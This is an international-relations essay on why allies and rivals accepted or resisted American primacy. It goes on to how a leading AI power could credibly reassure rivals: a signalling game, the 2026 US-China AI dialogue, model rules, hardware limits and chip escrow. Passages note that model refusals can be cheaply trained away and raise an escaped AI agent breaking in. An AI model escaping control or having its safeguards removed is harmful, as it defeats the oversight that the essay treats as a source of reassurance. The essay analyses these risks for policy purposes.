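Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, suggest that other countries would have resisted Japanese leadership more than American leadership because outsiders find it harder to influence Japanese policy. Nobody can test this, but it is an unusually direct claim that the leader's identity matters even when the leader is a democracy.

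The institutions worked in different ways:

- **NATO.** Twelve countries founded the alliance in 1949. Deudney and Ikenberry argue that its supporters wanted to restrain the Western European states from fighting each other and keep the United States in Europe, as well as deter the Soviet Union. Members planned their defence together and put forces under a joint command headed by an American general. When West Germany rearmed in 1955, its army came under this command, which made it less frightening to France.
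- **Bretton Woods.** At a conference in 1944, 44 countries agreed to create the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Members fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to sell foreign governments gold at $35 an ounce. If it printed too many dollars, they could exchange them for gold, as France did in the 1960s.
- **The Marshall Plan.** From 1948 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion to rebuild. It asked the recipients to plan their recovery together and encouraged them to unite. A leader that wanted to keep its allies weak would have dealt with each of them separately.

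These arrangements limited the United States less than they limited the other members. It initially had roughly a third of the votes in the IMF, and the NATO treaty lets each country decide what help to send to a member under attack. Still, in 1965 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the Senate that the United States had more than 4,300 treaties and international agreements, each of which reduced its freedom of action. He thought the agreements were worth it because they made other countries' behaviour easier to predict.

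Leaving also became harder over time, as companies came to depend on American customers and armies on American equipment. Ikenberry mentions the huge cost of setting up an alternative as one reason the other major powers stayed. However, a country may stay in an alliance it dislikes because leaving would be worse, so staying does not prove that members were content.

### Whether Europeans asked for American leadership

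The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called American influence in Western Europe an "empire by invitation". He kept the phrase in the subtitle of his 2003 book, *The United States and Western Europe since 1945*, though by then he was writing about how the two sides had drifted apart.

The United States had brought most of its soldiers home from Europe by 1947, and many Europeans worried that it would lose interest in them. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, pressed for an American commitment to defend Western Europe. In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty, partly to show Washington that they were willing to help defend themselves. Talks on what became NATO began that month. Governments that mainly feared American domination would have had no reason to seek an American commitment.

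Governments issued the invitations, and some of their citizens opposed them. The French and Italian communist parties, which had millions of voters, opposed the American presence. In 1948 the CIA secretly funded campaigning against the communists in Italy's election. West Germany and Japan formed their ties to the United States while under occupation, and Japan agreed to host American bases as part of the settlement that ended its occupation.

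Even where the invitation was sincere, it does not show why Europeans wanted the Americans there. They may have trusted the United States or had no other protection from the Soviet Union.

### Other reasons not to resist

#### Fear of the Soviet Union

This explains the timing well. In February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. It also fits Walt's theory that states ally against whoever threatens them most, since the Soviet army was much closer to Paris than the American army was.

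NATO has doubled from 16 members to 32 since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which suggests that fear of the Soviet Union was not the only reason states accepted American primacy. The realist Kenneth Waltz had expected Germany and Japan to edge away from the United States once that threat was gone. In his introduction to *America Unrivaled*, a collection of essays on this puzzle, Ikenberry (2002) points out that China and Russia complained about American power but did not form a military alliance against it. He quotes Walt, who found their efforts "half-hearted and ineffective".

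NATO's growth is weaker evidence for Ikenberry's argument than it looks, because most of the new members joined out of fear of Russia. Japan also had new reasons to want American protection, as North Korea built missiles and China grew stronger. The Western European members are a better test, because few of them expected a Russian attack in the 1990s but they stayed in the alliance.

#### Dependence on American money and troops

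"Crisis of the Old Order," the first chapter of Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan*, describes protection and open markets as "services" that the United States provided to other states. Western Europe badly needed them in the 1940s. By the 1990s it was rich enough to defend itself, but relying on the United States was cheaper.

Dependence does not really explain acceptance without trust, though, because a government that expected the United States to abuse its position would have tried to become less dependent, even at some expense. France tried to do this, while the Netherlands, which was also under American protection, did not.

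#### Distance

The United States has no great power next to it and is an ocean away from its main allies. Ikenberry (2014), in *The illusion of geopolitics*, accepts that this geography made it look less threatening and led other countries to worry more about being abandoned than dominated.

The experience of countries near the United States supports this explanation. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow the elected government of Guatemala, whose land reform had taken property from an American company. Guatemalans could read American newspapers too, and their country belonged to the Organization of American States, but neither press access nor membership protected them. Ikenberry concedes in another essay, Democracy Journal's *A World of Our Making*, that in Asia, Latin America and the developing world the liberal order gave way to "more traditional imperial and great-power domination".

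#### An overwhelming lead

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance after the Cold War was durable and peaceful. In his view, the United States was so far ahead that no realistic coalition could match it, so other states had little to gain from trying. Alliances also use their members' strength less efficiently than a single country does. By the end of the 1990s, the United States accounted for about 80% of the world's military research spending. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, described how the gap had grown as Russia declined and Japan stagnated.

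The argument works for the 1990s but not for the 1940s. The Soviet Union came out of the war much poorer than the United States and without nuclear weapons, yet it resisted from the start. A large gap in power may persuade states to give in on matters they care little about, but it did not stop the Soviet government from resisting when it thought its survival was at stake.

Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* also rejects the claim that such a world is peaceful, noting that the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. A weak state that the United States regards as an enemy has no other great power to protect it, so it may try to build nuclear weapons, as North Korea did. If resistance were futile, such states would have given in. America's allies could also have built large nuclear forces but mostly chose not to, which suggests that they felt safer than North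 Korea did.

These explanations overlap, and none covers every case. Western Europe probably aligned with the United States mainly because it feared the Soviet Union, but American restraint better explains why it stayed aligned so long and resisted so little. Restraint did not make the United States acceptable everywhere, and its acceptance in Europe seems to have depended partly on its distance from the continent.

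### When the allies and the United States disagreed

Disputes are a better test of American restraint than ordinary cooperation, because they gave the United States a reason to use its power against its allies.

In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. President Eisenhower wanted them to withdraw. Britain was running short of dollars, and the United States blocked its access to IMF money until it agreed to leave. The IMF was one of the institutions meant to reassure America's allies, and the United States had used it to coerce the closest of them. Britain and France responded to American pressure in opposite ways. Britain decided to stay on better terms with Washington, while France decided that it could not rely on the Americans and put more effort into its nuclear programme.

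France went further in 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's joint command and told the United States to remove its troops from France. He thought the Americans might drag France into their wars, and he doubted they would risk their own cities to defend French ones. The United States removed its troops, NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium, and France stayed in the alliance.

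Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union used its army to punish disobedient allies in Europe. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, the Soviet army crushed its government within days. The pact's members abandoned it as soon as they safely could. The contrast between the two countries is some of the best evidence that the leader's identity matters, because both had the power to punish a disobedient ally.

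The United States has a worse record on economic rules. By 1971 foreign governments held far more dollars than it could exchange for gold at the promised price. President Nixon ended the exchange without consulting them and put a 10% tax on imports. He lifted the tax four months later, after the other governments had agreed to new exchange rates, but by 1973 the system of fixed rates had collapsed. The United States had kept the rule only while doing so was easy. Its allies protested but had no alternative to the dollar and still needed American troops.

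In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without clear approval from the UN Security Council. France and Germany campaigned against the war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory, but none of the three countries armed itself against the United States. Some political scientists call such diplomatic obstruction "soft balancing". The realist Christopher Layne sees a different response, "leash-slipping", in which states build their own capabilities to become more independent of the United States, even though they do not expect it to attack them. Europe's Galileo satellites are an example.

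American allies in Europe therefore had good reason to think they could disobey the United States without being invaded, but much less reason to think it would keep to rules it no longer liked.

### The states that did not accept

Countries' responses to American primacy depended heavily on their relationship with the United States and the Soviet Union.

| State | Situation after the war | Response |
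|---|---|---|
| Britain | Wartime ally, short of money | Asked for an alliance |
| France | Wartime ally, recently under German occupation | Joined NATO, then left its command in 1966 |
| West Germany and Japan | Defeated and under occupation | Became allies |
| India | Independent from 1947 | Joined neither side and took aid from both |
| Czechoslovakia | Under Soviet pressure | Accepted an invitation to discuss Marshall aid, then withdrew on Moscow's orders |
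| Soviet Union | Wartime ally, then main adversary | Refused Marshall aid and built a rival bloc |

The United States had formally offered Marshall aid to the Soviet Union as well. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, went to Paris in the summer of 1947 to discuss it but soon walked out. Recipients had to reveal information about their economies and plan together, and Stalin feared this would loosen his hold on Eastern Europe. Some American officials had hoped he would refuse. In 1949 the Soviet Union set up its own economic organisation, Comecon.

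The Soviet Union attended the Bretton Woods conference but never joined the IMF, where the United States and its friends would have outvoted it. It did join the United Nations, where it could veto Security Council decisions, but it rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have removed the veto over punishing violations of nuclear rules. This suggests that Stalin was willing to join an institution with the United States if he could block its decisions, but not if he had to rely on American restraint.

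Measures that reassured allies could also alarm the adversary. Putting the new West German army under NATO command made France feel safer, but it also strengthened the alliance facing the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union founded the Warsaw Pact about a week after West Germany joined NATO.

Ikenberry's best example of an adversary's consent is the Soviet Union's acceptance of a united Germany inside NATO in 1990. He argues in *After Victory* that Soviet leaders agreed partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to take advantage of them. These institutions may have helped, but the Soviet Union was also close to bankruptcy, and it got specific commitments. Germany limited its forces to 370,000, paid for Soviet troops to go home, and agreed that no foreign NATO forces would be stationed in the former East Germany. The Soviet Union also kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so it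 could still protect itself if it was wrong about Western intentions.

NATO later admitted most of the Soviet Union's former allies, over Russian objections. Members had a say in each other's decisions under its rules, but Russia did not. Whether or not the expansion was justified, many Russian officials concluded that they had been wrong to trust the West.

China has accepted American primacy more selectively. It opposes American alliances in Asia, but it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and still wants to keep the trading system open. An adversary can thus accept the parts of a leader's order that make it richer while building up its military to oppose the rest.

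A leader that needs only its friends' consent can offer them protection and a share in its decisions. Its main adversary cannot expect protection, because it fears the leader. The Soviet cases suggest that an adversary will want specific limits on the leader, the power to block decisions, or weapons of its own that keep it safe if the leader breaks its word. This bargain is much harder for the leader because it has to give up some of its advantage.

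### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. A year later he ordered it out of 66 more organisations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) said that they operated "contrary to U.S. national interests, security, economic prosperity, or sovereignty". The list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), has 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it. They include the UN climate convention, the International Law Commission and the UN register of arms transfers, and much smaller bodies such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee. NATO, the IMF and the World Bank are not on it.

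These withdrawals are a problem for Ikenberry's theory. He had written that the separation of powers would make it hard for one leader to change course abruptly, but Trump did so with a memorandum. In 2018 Ikenberry published an essay, *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*. He was less confident in February 2026, when a student, Keith Maben, interviewed him for *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*. He said that collapse had become more likely and that the administration was deliberately trying to dismantle the order.

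Ikenberry still thinks institutions are "very hard to kill". The United States cannot formally leave NATO without Congress's approval, though a president can weaken the alliance from within. He expects Canada, Japan, the Western Europeans and others to keep many institutions going in the hope that a later American government will return. Consistent with his theory, American commitments have held best where Congress wrote them into law and where the United States would lose most by leaving, and much less well in bodies it could leave with little loss.

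Walt argues in *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026) that earlier presidents of both parties believed a liberal order was good for the United States and for the world. In his view, Trump instead uses American power to extract "concessions, tribute, and displays of deference" from allies and adversaries alike (quoted in Foreign Affairs, *America the Predatory Hegemon*, 2026). Trump has imposed tariffs on American allies and threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, a founding member of NATO. If Walt is right, a change of government can turn a restrained leader into a predatory one.

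The economic historian Robert Skidelsky thinks the restraint was never very strong. In *What comes after America's retreat?* (2026), he writes that the United States was in practice unaccountable, because it alone was truly sovereign, and that no country can sustain such a role for ever. Gideon Rose's *After Hegemony* likewise describes a country grown tired of the burdens of leadership. Wohlforth had warned in 1999 that the main threat to American primacy was the United States losing interest in the rest of the world, rather than other states combining against it.

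Opinions also differ on whether the damage will last. Nye (2025) thought it might not be clear until 2029 whether this was a lasting decline or another temporary disruption. Philip Gordon, a former adviser to Kamala Harris, argues in *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) that the next president should update American leadership and win back public support for it. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, predicts a fragmented world of overlapping regional orders and weaker universal institutions, which will become harder to reverse.

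American allies have so far complained, raised their defence spending and looked for other trading partners, but they have not formed an alliance against the United States. It is too early to say whether this is because they still trust it to some degree or because they cannot quickly replace its protection.

Ikenberry does not expect other countries to turn from the United States to China. He told Maben that international leadership requires independent courts and civil society, and that Xi Jinping had put the security of his regime ahead of both. Many poorer countries already have close ties to China, but he thinks democracies such as India and Brazil may look for a "third way" between Washington and Beijing.

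He also thinks a more conventional American president would find it hard to win back the allies' trust, because they now know that voters can elect someone like Trump twice. A new president might have only four or eight years before the other party returned to power. Ikenberry proposes that Congress take back control over tariffs and security, so that other countries don't have to depend on one person's promises.

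## Promises and signals a leader can give its rivals

A leader gives up nothing by promising not to abuse its AI advantage, and an aggressive leader has good reason to make the same promise. Rivals will therefore give more weight to promises that would hurt the leader to break, or to acts that an aggressive leader would not want to copy. Political scientists call these costly signals.

Patell and Guest apply the idea to an American lead in AI. They use four kinds of signal, which the political scientist Kai Quek distinguished by when a state pays and whether its later behaviour affects the price:

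- Tying hands: the leader pays only if it breaks its word. For example, a president who publicly promises to respect other countries' sovereignty might lose the trust of voters and allies by attacking one of them.
- Sunk costs: the leader pays at once, whatever it does later, like a government that mobilises its army in a crisis.
- Installment costs: the leader pays later, again whatever it does, like a government that has to maintain a base abroad.
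- Reducible costs: the leader pays at once but gets something back if it behaves well, for instance by leaving valuable assets with a third party.

All four are harder to use when the leader stands to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it will be much more powerful by the time it has to keep its word. A penalty of $100 billion is serious today, but it would hurt only about a tenth as much if AI made the American economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, which is that a restrained leader may later become aggressive, as their attack threshold assumed. No official has ever had such an advantage, so even a long record of restraint is limited evidence of how anyone would behave with one.

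### A public promise as a game

Patell and Guest's model of tying hands has two kinds of leader. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominating its rival, while an aggressive one gains V_D. Only the leader knows which kind it is. The game has three steps:

1. The leader either refuses to make any promise or publicly promises not to dominate the rival. Breaking the promise would cost it m.
2. The rival attacks or waits. An attack ends the game and costs each side c.
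3. If the rival waited, the leader gets a decisive advantage and either dominates the rival or leaves it alone. Domination would cost the rival more than c. If the leader leaves it alone, both sides get 0.

Suppose, for illustration, that V_D is 50 and c is 10. An aggressive leader gets 50 − m by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least 50. If m were 20, the leader would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it for a gain of 30.

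When m is at least 50, both kinds of leader make the promise and keep it. The rival cannot tell them apart but has no need to attack either one. An aggressive leader always copies a restrained one here, because it gets 0 by keeping the promise, whereas refusing to promise would bring an attack and a loss of 10.

The promise can separate the two kinds of leader only if an aggressive leader would rather fight a war than leave its advantage unused. It might prefer war if it expected the rival to build its own superintelligence. Let r be its loss from leaving the advantage unused. It refuses to promise only if keeping the promise and breaking it would each be at least as bad as war. Keeping it is that bad if r is at least c, which is 10, and breaking it is that bad if m is at least V_D + c, which is 60.

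The table shows what an aggressive leader would get from each choice.

| m | r | Promises, then dominates | Promises and keeps its word | Refuses, and the rival attacks | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 0 | −10 | Break the promise |
| 55 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −10 | Keep the promise |
| 55 | 15 | −5 | −15 | −10 | Break the promise |
| 70 | 15 | −20 | −15 | −10 | Refuse to promise |

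A leader that fears losing its advantage may therefore break a promise that a calmer one would keep. In the last row, the rival correctly learns that the leader is aggressive, but still ends up at war with it. The signal's only benefit is that it keeps the rival from mistaking a restrained leader for an aggressive one.

Which country leads could affect both sides of this comparison. A country that depends heavily on allies and trade has more to lose by breaking a promise, and one with old territorial claims may have more to gain. Even in the same country, a later president might value domination at 80 and so gain 25 by breaking a promise with an m of 55.

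Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could make m large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter little to a country that dominated them all. The United States would still lose something by breaking its promise, since it could probably outgrow its rivals peacefully and keep its reputation.

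### Why spending money does not help

Suppose the leader instead tries to prove its good intentions by accepting a sunk cost at the start. A restrained leader would give up as much as 10 to avoid an attack that would make it lose 10. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 60, because avoiding the attack saves it 10 and lets it gain 50 from domination. The aggressive leader can therefore match any sunk cost a restrained leader would accept, so rivals can't tell the two apart. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

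Sunk costs are more useful for making threats than for reassuring a rival. A government determined to fight over an island will pay more to mobilise its army than one that is bluffing, so its rival can learn something from the spending. But when a leader offers reassurance, the kind its rival most needs to identify, one with hostile intentions, is also the kind willing to pay most to appear safe.

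This argument assumes that the payment leaves V_D unchanged. A leader could also give up some of the weapons it would need to dominate others. If that cut V_D from 50 to 5, a penalty of only 5 for breaking its promise would be enough to deter it.

### Gorbachev's arms cuts

In the 1980s, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded many Western officials that his country was less dangerous than they had thought. In December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty banning their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. A year later Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would unilaterally cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, and 10,000 tanks. The cuts included six tank divisions in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

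The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) why people believed Gorbachev. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with another state than exploit it. To prove this, a trustworthy state has to make a concession too big for an untrustworthy one to accept, but small enough that it can survive if the other side takes advantage. A Soviet government that hoped to invade or intimidate Western Europe would have wanted to keep its tanks there. One that mainly wanted security could manage with fewer, and it still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

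Gorbachev's earlier gestures, which required less sacrifice, had achieved less. When he suspended nuclear tests in 1985, the Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. Even the 1988 cuts did not convince everyone. Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over and suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western allies. Many of the remaining doubts faded after the Soviet Union let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall later that year.

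Nikita Khrushchev had announced a larger cut, of 1.2 million troops, in January 1960 without winning much trust. He said nuclear missiles had made the troops unnecessary, so Western governments learned little about his aims from the cut. An AI leader that scrapped its tanks because AI weapons had replaced them would win little trust for the same reason.

Gorbachev also needed to save money because the Soviet economy was in trouble. That makes his cuts weaker evidence of good intentions, though an aggressive government with the same problem could have cut something other than the forces facing Western Europe.

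Gorbachev's method would be difficult to copy with AI. Western officials could count Soviet tanks, which would have taken years to replace, whereas software takes minutes to copy. The same AI model might also design both medicines and weapons, so a leader may find it hard to give up the dangerous part and keep the rest. Gorbachev was also reducing the power of a declining country, while an AI leader would have to reassure its rivals as its power grew quickly.

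### Promises proposed for AI

Mazarr suggests that the United States adopt his proposed pledge not to attack rivals' AI projects as official doctrine and be open about how it is keeping the pledge. He concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to work, but thinks a pledge would give them a starting point for cooperating against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

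Such a pledge would do most to reduce the danger that a leader will attack a challenger to protect its monopoly. It would not limit what the leader could do with superintelligence afterwards.

Nuclear powers have made similar pledges with mixed results. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Its small arsenal made the promise easier to believe for decades, but American officials have become more doubtful as the arsenal has grown past 600 warheads. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, but East German military records later showed that the Warsaw Pact had planned for early nuclear strikes. Rivals therefore have reason to judge a pledge partly by whether the leader's forces are consistent with it.

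#### Rules for the models

A model specification is a developer's document setting out how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. An AI that followed the rule would refuse to help with an attack that threatened another country's survival.

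Developers cannot yet make models follow their specifications reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. The government could make this harder by recording each time someone removed the rule, limiting access to the altered models, and changing the specification only through a public process. These steps would raise m slightly, since officials would have to break several rules and might leave evidence.

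#### Congress and secret programmes

Patell and Guest also suggest that Congress have more say before the United States launches a first strike, meaning an attack intended to stop the other side from retaliating. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents ordered strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without congressional approval. In 2014, 2021 and 2023, members of Congress introduced bills to strengthen its role, but none became law.

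The wording would matter because the 2014 bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. The president could also order the strike as a covert action. The law normally requires him to inform the congressional intelligence committees beforehand, but he can sometimes tell only eight senior members of Congress, or inform Congress afterwards.

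The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons through Special Access Programs. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programs, so that only a few members of Congress and their staff learn about them. To calm rivals, Patell and Guest propose ending such waivers for weapons developed with AI. They warn that announcing the change could instead alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

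A rival could observe only part of what each measure does.

| Measure | What a rival could observe | What it probably could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge not to attack AI projects | The text, and any open attack | Who carried out a deniable cyberattack |
| Sovereignty rule in model specifications | The published rule, and how public models behave | Whether the military has a copy without it |
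| Congressional approval of first strikes | The law, and public votes | Covert action approved by the president |
| Oversight of secret programmes | The reporting rules | The programmes themselves |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Their past decisions | How they would use a decisive advantage |

Institutional measures would probably be more believable from the United States than from China, whose legislature has never voted down a government bill. But America's rivals have watched presidents bypass Congress, so they would probably not treat a new law as a guarantee. Patell and Guest think several of these measures together might reassure a rival that was unsure of American intentions, but not one already convinced that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it.

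### The US-China dialogue on AI

In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese statement used the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that negotiators had already held a first discussion as part of trade talks. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

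A false alarm may have encouraged the September negotiations between China and the US on AI. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?") retells a CNN story about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship that spring. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation before a senior analyst caught the mistake. CNN published the story two days before the negotiations, though neither government has publicly connected the incident to the talks.

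Before the November round of talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways to test models before release and keep humans in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

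Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not what it meant. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

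Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers many more decisions but is vaguer. An officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets an hour counts as "involved", and a foreign government could not tell whether the officer had checked any of the targets.

#### What the two governments have not settled

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The results reported from Shenzhen left these questions open.

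Huxiu adds that the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether a threat is serious, and that Beijing does not want Washington to decide alone. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue") for the talks to set deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. Without consequences, a government that hid an incident would risk little more than embarrassment, so m would be small.

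Companies will often learn of an incident before their governments do. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A channel between Washington and Beijing would help little in a crisis if companies could wait that long to tell their own governments. Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, that the next talks cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

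The channel could still prevent a war that starts by mistake, for instance if a quick warning convinced Chinese officials that a break-in by an escaped American AI agent was not an attack. But they would learn little from it about how the United States would use superintelligence. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also kept chip controls, one of China's main complaints, off the agenda for the talks.

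### Whether the companies' calls to slow down reassured Beijing

The company leaders who called for slower development in September may have helped put AI on the summit's agenda, but there is little evidence that they made China less afraid of an American lead.

Chinese experts had some reason to be suspicious of these calls, because a leading company gives up almost nothing by asking everyone to slow down. If the others refuse, it can carry on as before, and if they agree, it stays ahead. A cynical company might therefore say the same thing as an honest one. Beijing would learn more from a company that slowed down alone, because that company would lose customers and the American lead might shrink.

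Trump's stated wish to stay ahead of China probably mattered more to Beijing than anything the companies said, because unlike them, he could order an attack on China.

After talking to people including a former OpenAI engineer and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, Yuyuan Tantian thought cooperation had become more likely than a few months earlier because both governments were willing to talk. McNerney suggested that California could act first if Washington was slow. California could regulate the companies based there, but it could not promise China anything about how the American military would use their models.

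## Limits on the leader that rivals can check

A rival that doubts the leader's promises might still believe in a limit that the leader cannot remove. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes it very difficult or impossible for a country to trample others later. The limit would also bind an aggressive government that succeeded a restrained one, so the rival would not have to predict who will govern the leading country in ten years. It is hard to find a limit that lasts and that outsiders can confirm.

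### Limits built into models and chips

The leader could guarantee that its AI lacks the abilities most useful for domination, such as designing superweapons or running devastating cyberattacks. Or it could keep these abilities and guarantee that the AI will refuse to use them to threaten another country's survival, even if the government orders it to. The first guarantee requires deliberate work, because dangerous abilities tend to appear as models become more generally capable. The second fails if someone retrains the model to obey.

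Both guarantees also leave gaps. A model that refuses to design weapons might still invent better sensors and materials, which engineers could then put into weapons. Blocking all such research would also stop much useful science. Since AI helps to build new AI, a limited model could also help to build an unlimited one. Patell and Guest consider making each model help only with successors that carry the same limit. They warn that this would be extremely hard, and that a badly chosen rule could become permanent.

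The leader could instead build the limits into its hardware. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are tamper-resistant devices that would block an AI chip from running forbidden computations. Engineers from both countries could examine the devices, but the technology may take several years to develop. The devices also would not restrict chips without them.

### Computing power as a hostage

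In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds valuable property and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest think AI chips would work well as that property. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the host saw the United States attack a rival, it could seize or destroy the chips. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, whereas a leader that had deposited money might keep its promise until the last repayment and then attack.

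The chips would have to be worth more to the leader than domination. In the previous section's game, an aggressive leader gained 50 by dominating its rival, so losing chips worth 30 would not stop it. The chips might also lose value once AI had made them cheap or designed the weapons the leader wanted. Patell and Guest suggest, very speculatively, depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

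The leader might also take its property back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Choosing a host is also difficult, because a small neutral country might give in to the leader's threats, while a strong one might use the chips to make demands of its own.

### Weapons that fire only in defence

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. A rival's inspectors would have to confirm that the constraints were real, that the leader could not remove them, and that it was not building unconstrained replacements. The shields would also have to make up most of the leader's arsenal. Nuclear weapons have locks against unauthorised launch, but these restrain a rogue officer, not the government that holds the codes.

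A shield must also detect correctly whether an attack has begun. Its owner might fake the signs of an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. In negotiations, each side would favour a test that it secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest think a narrower rule might be easier to agree on, such as requiring a missile to disable itself on entering the rival's airspace, because the missile would only need to detect its own location.

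Purely defensive weapons can still help an aggressor. Missile defences fire only at incoming missiles, but a country planning a nuclear first strike would want them to stop its rival's surviving warheads when the rival retaliated. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason. A nuclear-armed rival might find a perfect missile defence more alarming than a few extra bombers.

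### Automatic penalties and the Iran snapback

An automatic penalty would take effect even if others were afraid to punish the leader. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres if the United States launches a first strike. Such a switch would give an enemy a reason to fake evidence of a strike. An override would reduce the danger of false alarms, but an aggressive leader could use it to escape the penalty.

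The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The Security Council normally needs nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions, so Russia or China could have blocked them. Under the snapback, if a participant reported serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

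France, Germany and Britain started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports that a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later. Sanctions under six earlier resolutions came back into force the next day, according to the news outlet Rudaw.

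The trigger worked as designed, but the penalty still depended on other countries to enforce it. Russia and China did not recognise the sanctions and said they would keep trading with Iran, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. Iran called the sanctions void because the United States had left the deal in 2018. It also planned to suspend an agreement with the UN's nuclear inspectors, so the penalty risked cutting off information that any future deal would need.

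People also decided when to trigger the return of UN sanctions on Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the three European governments had offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium.

Iran was far weaker than the countries punishing it, but a leader with a decisive advantage could threaten any government that tried to impose sanctions. A switch inside the leader's data centres would avoid this problem only if the leader had no other data centres.

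### Known systems and secret ones

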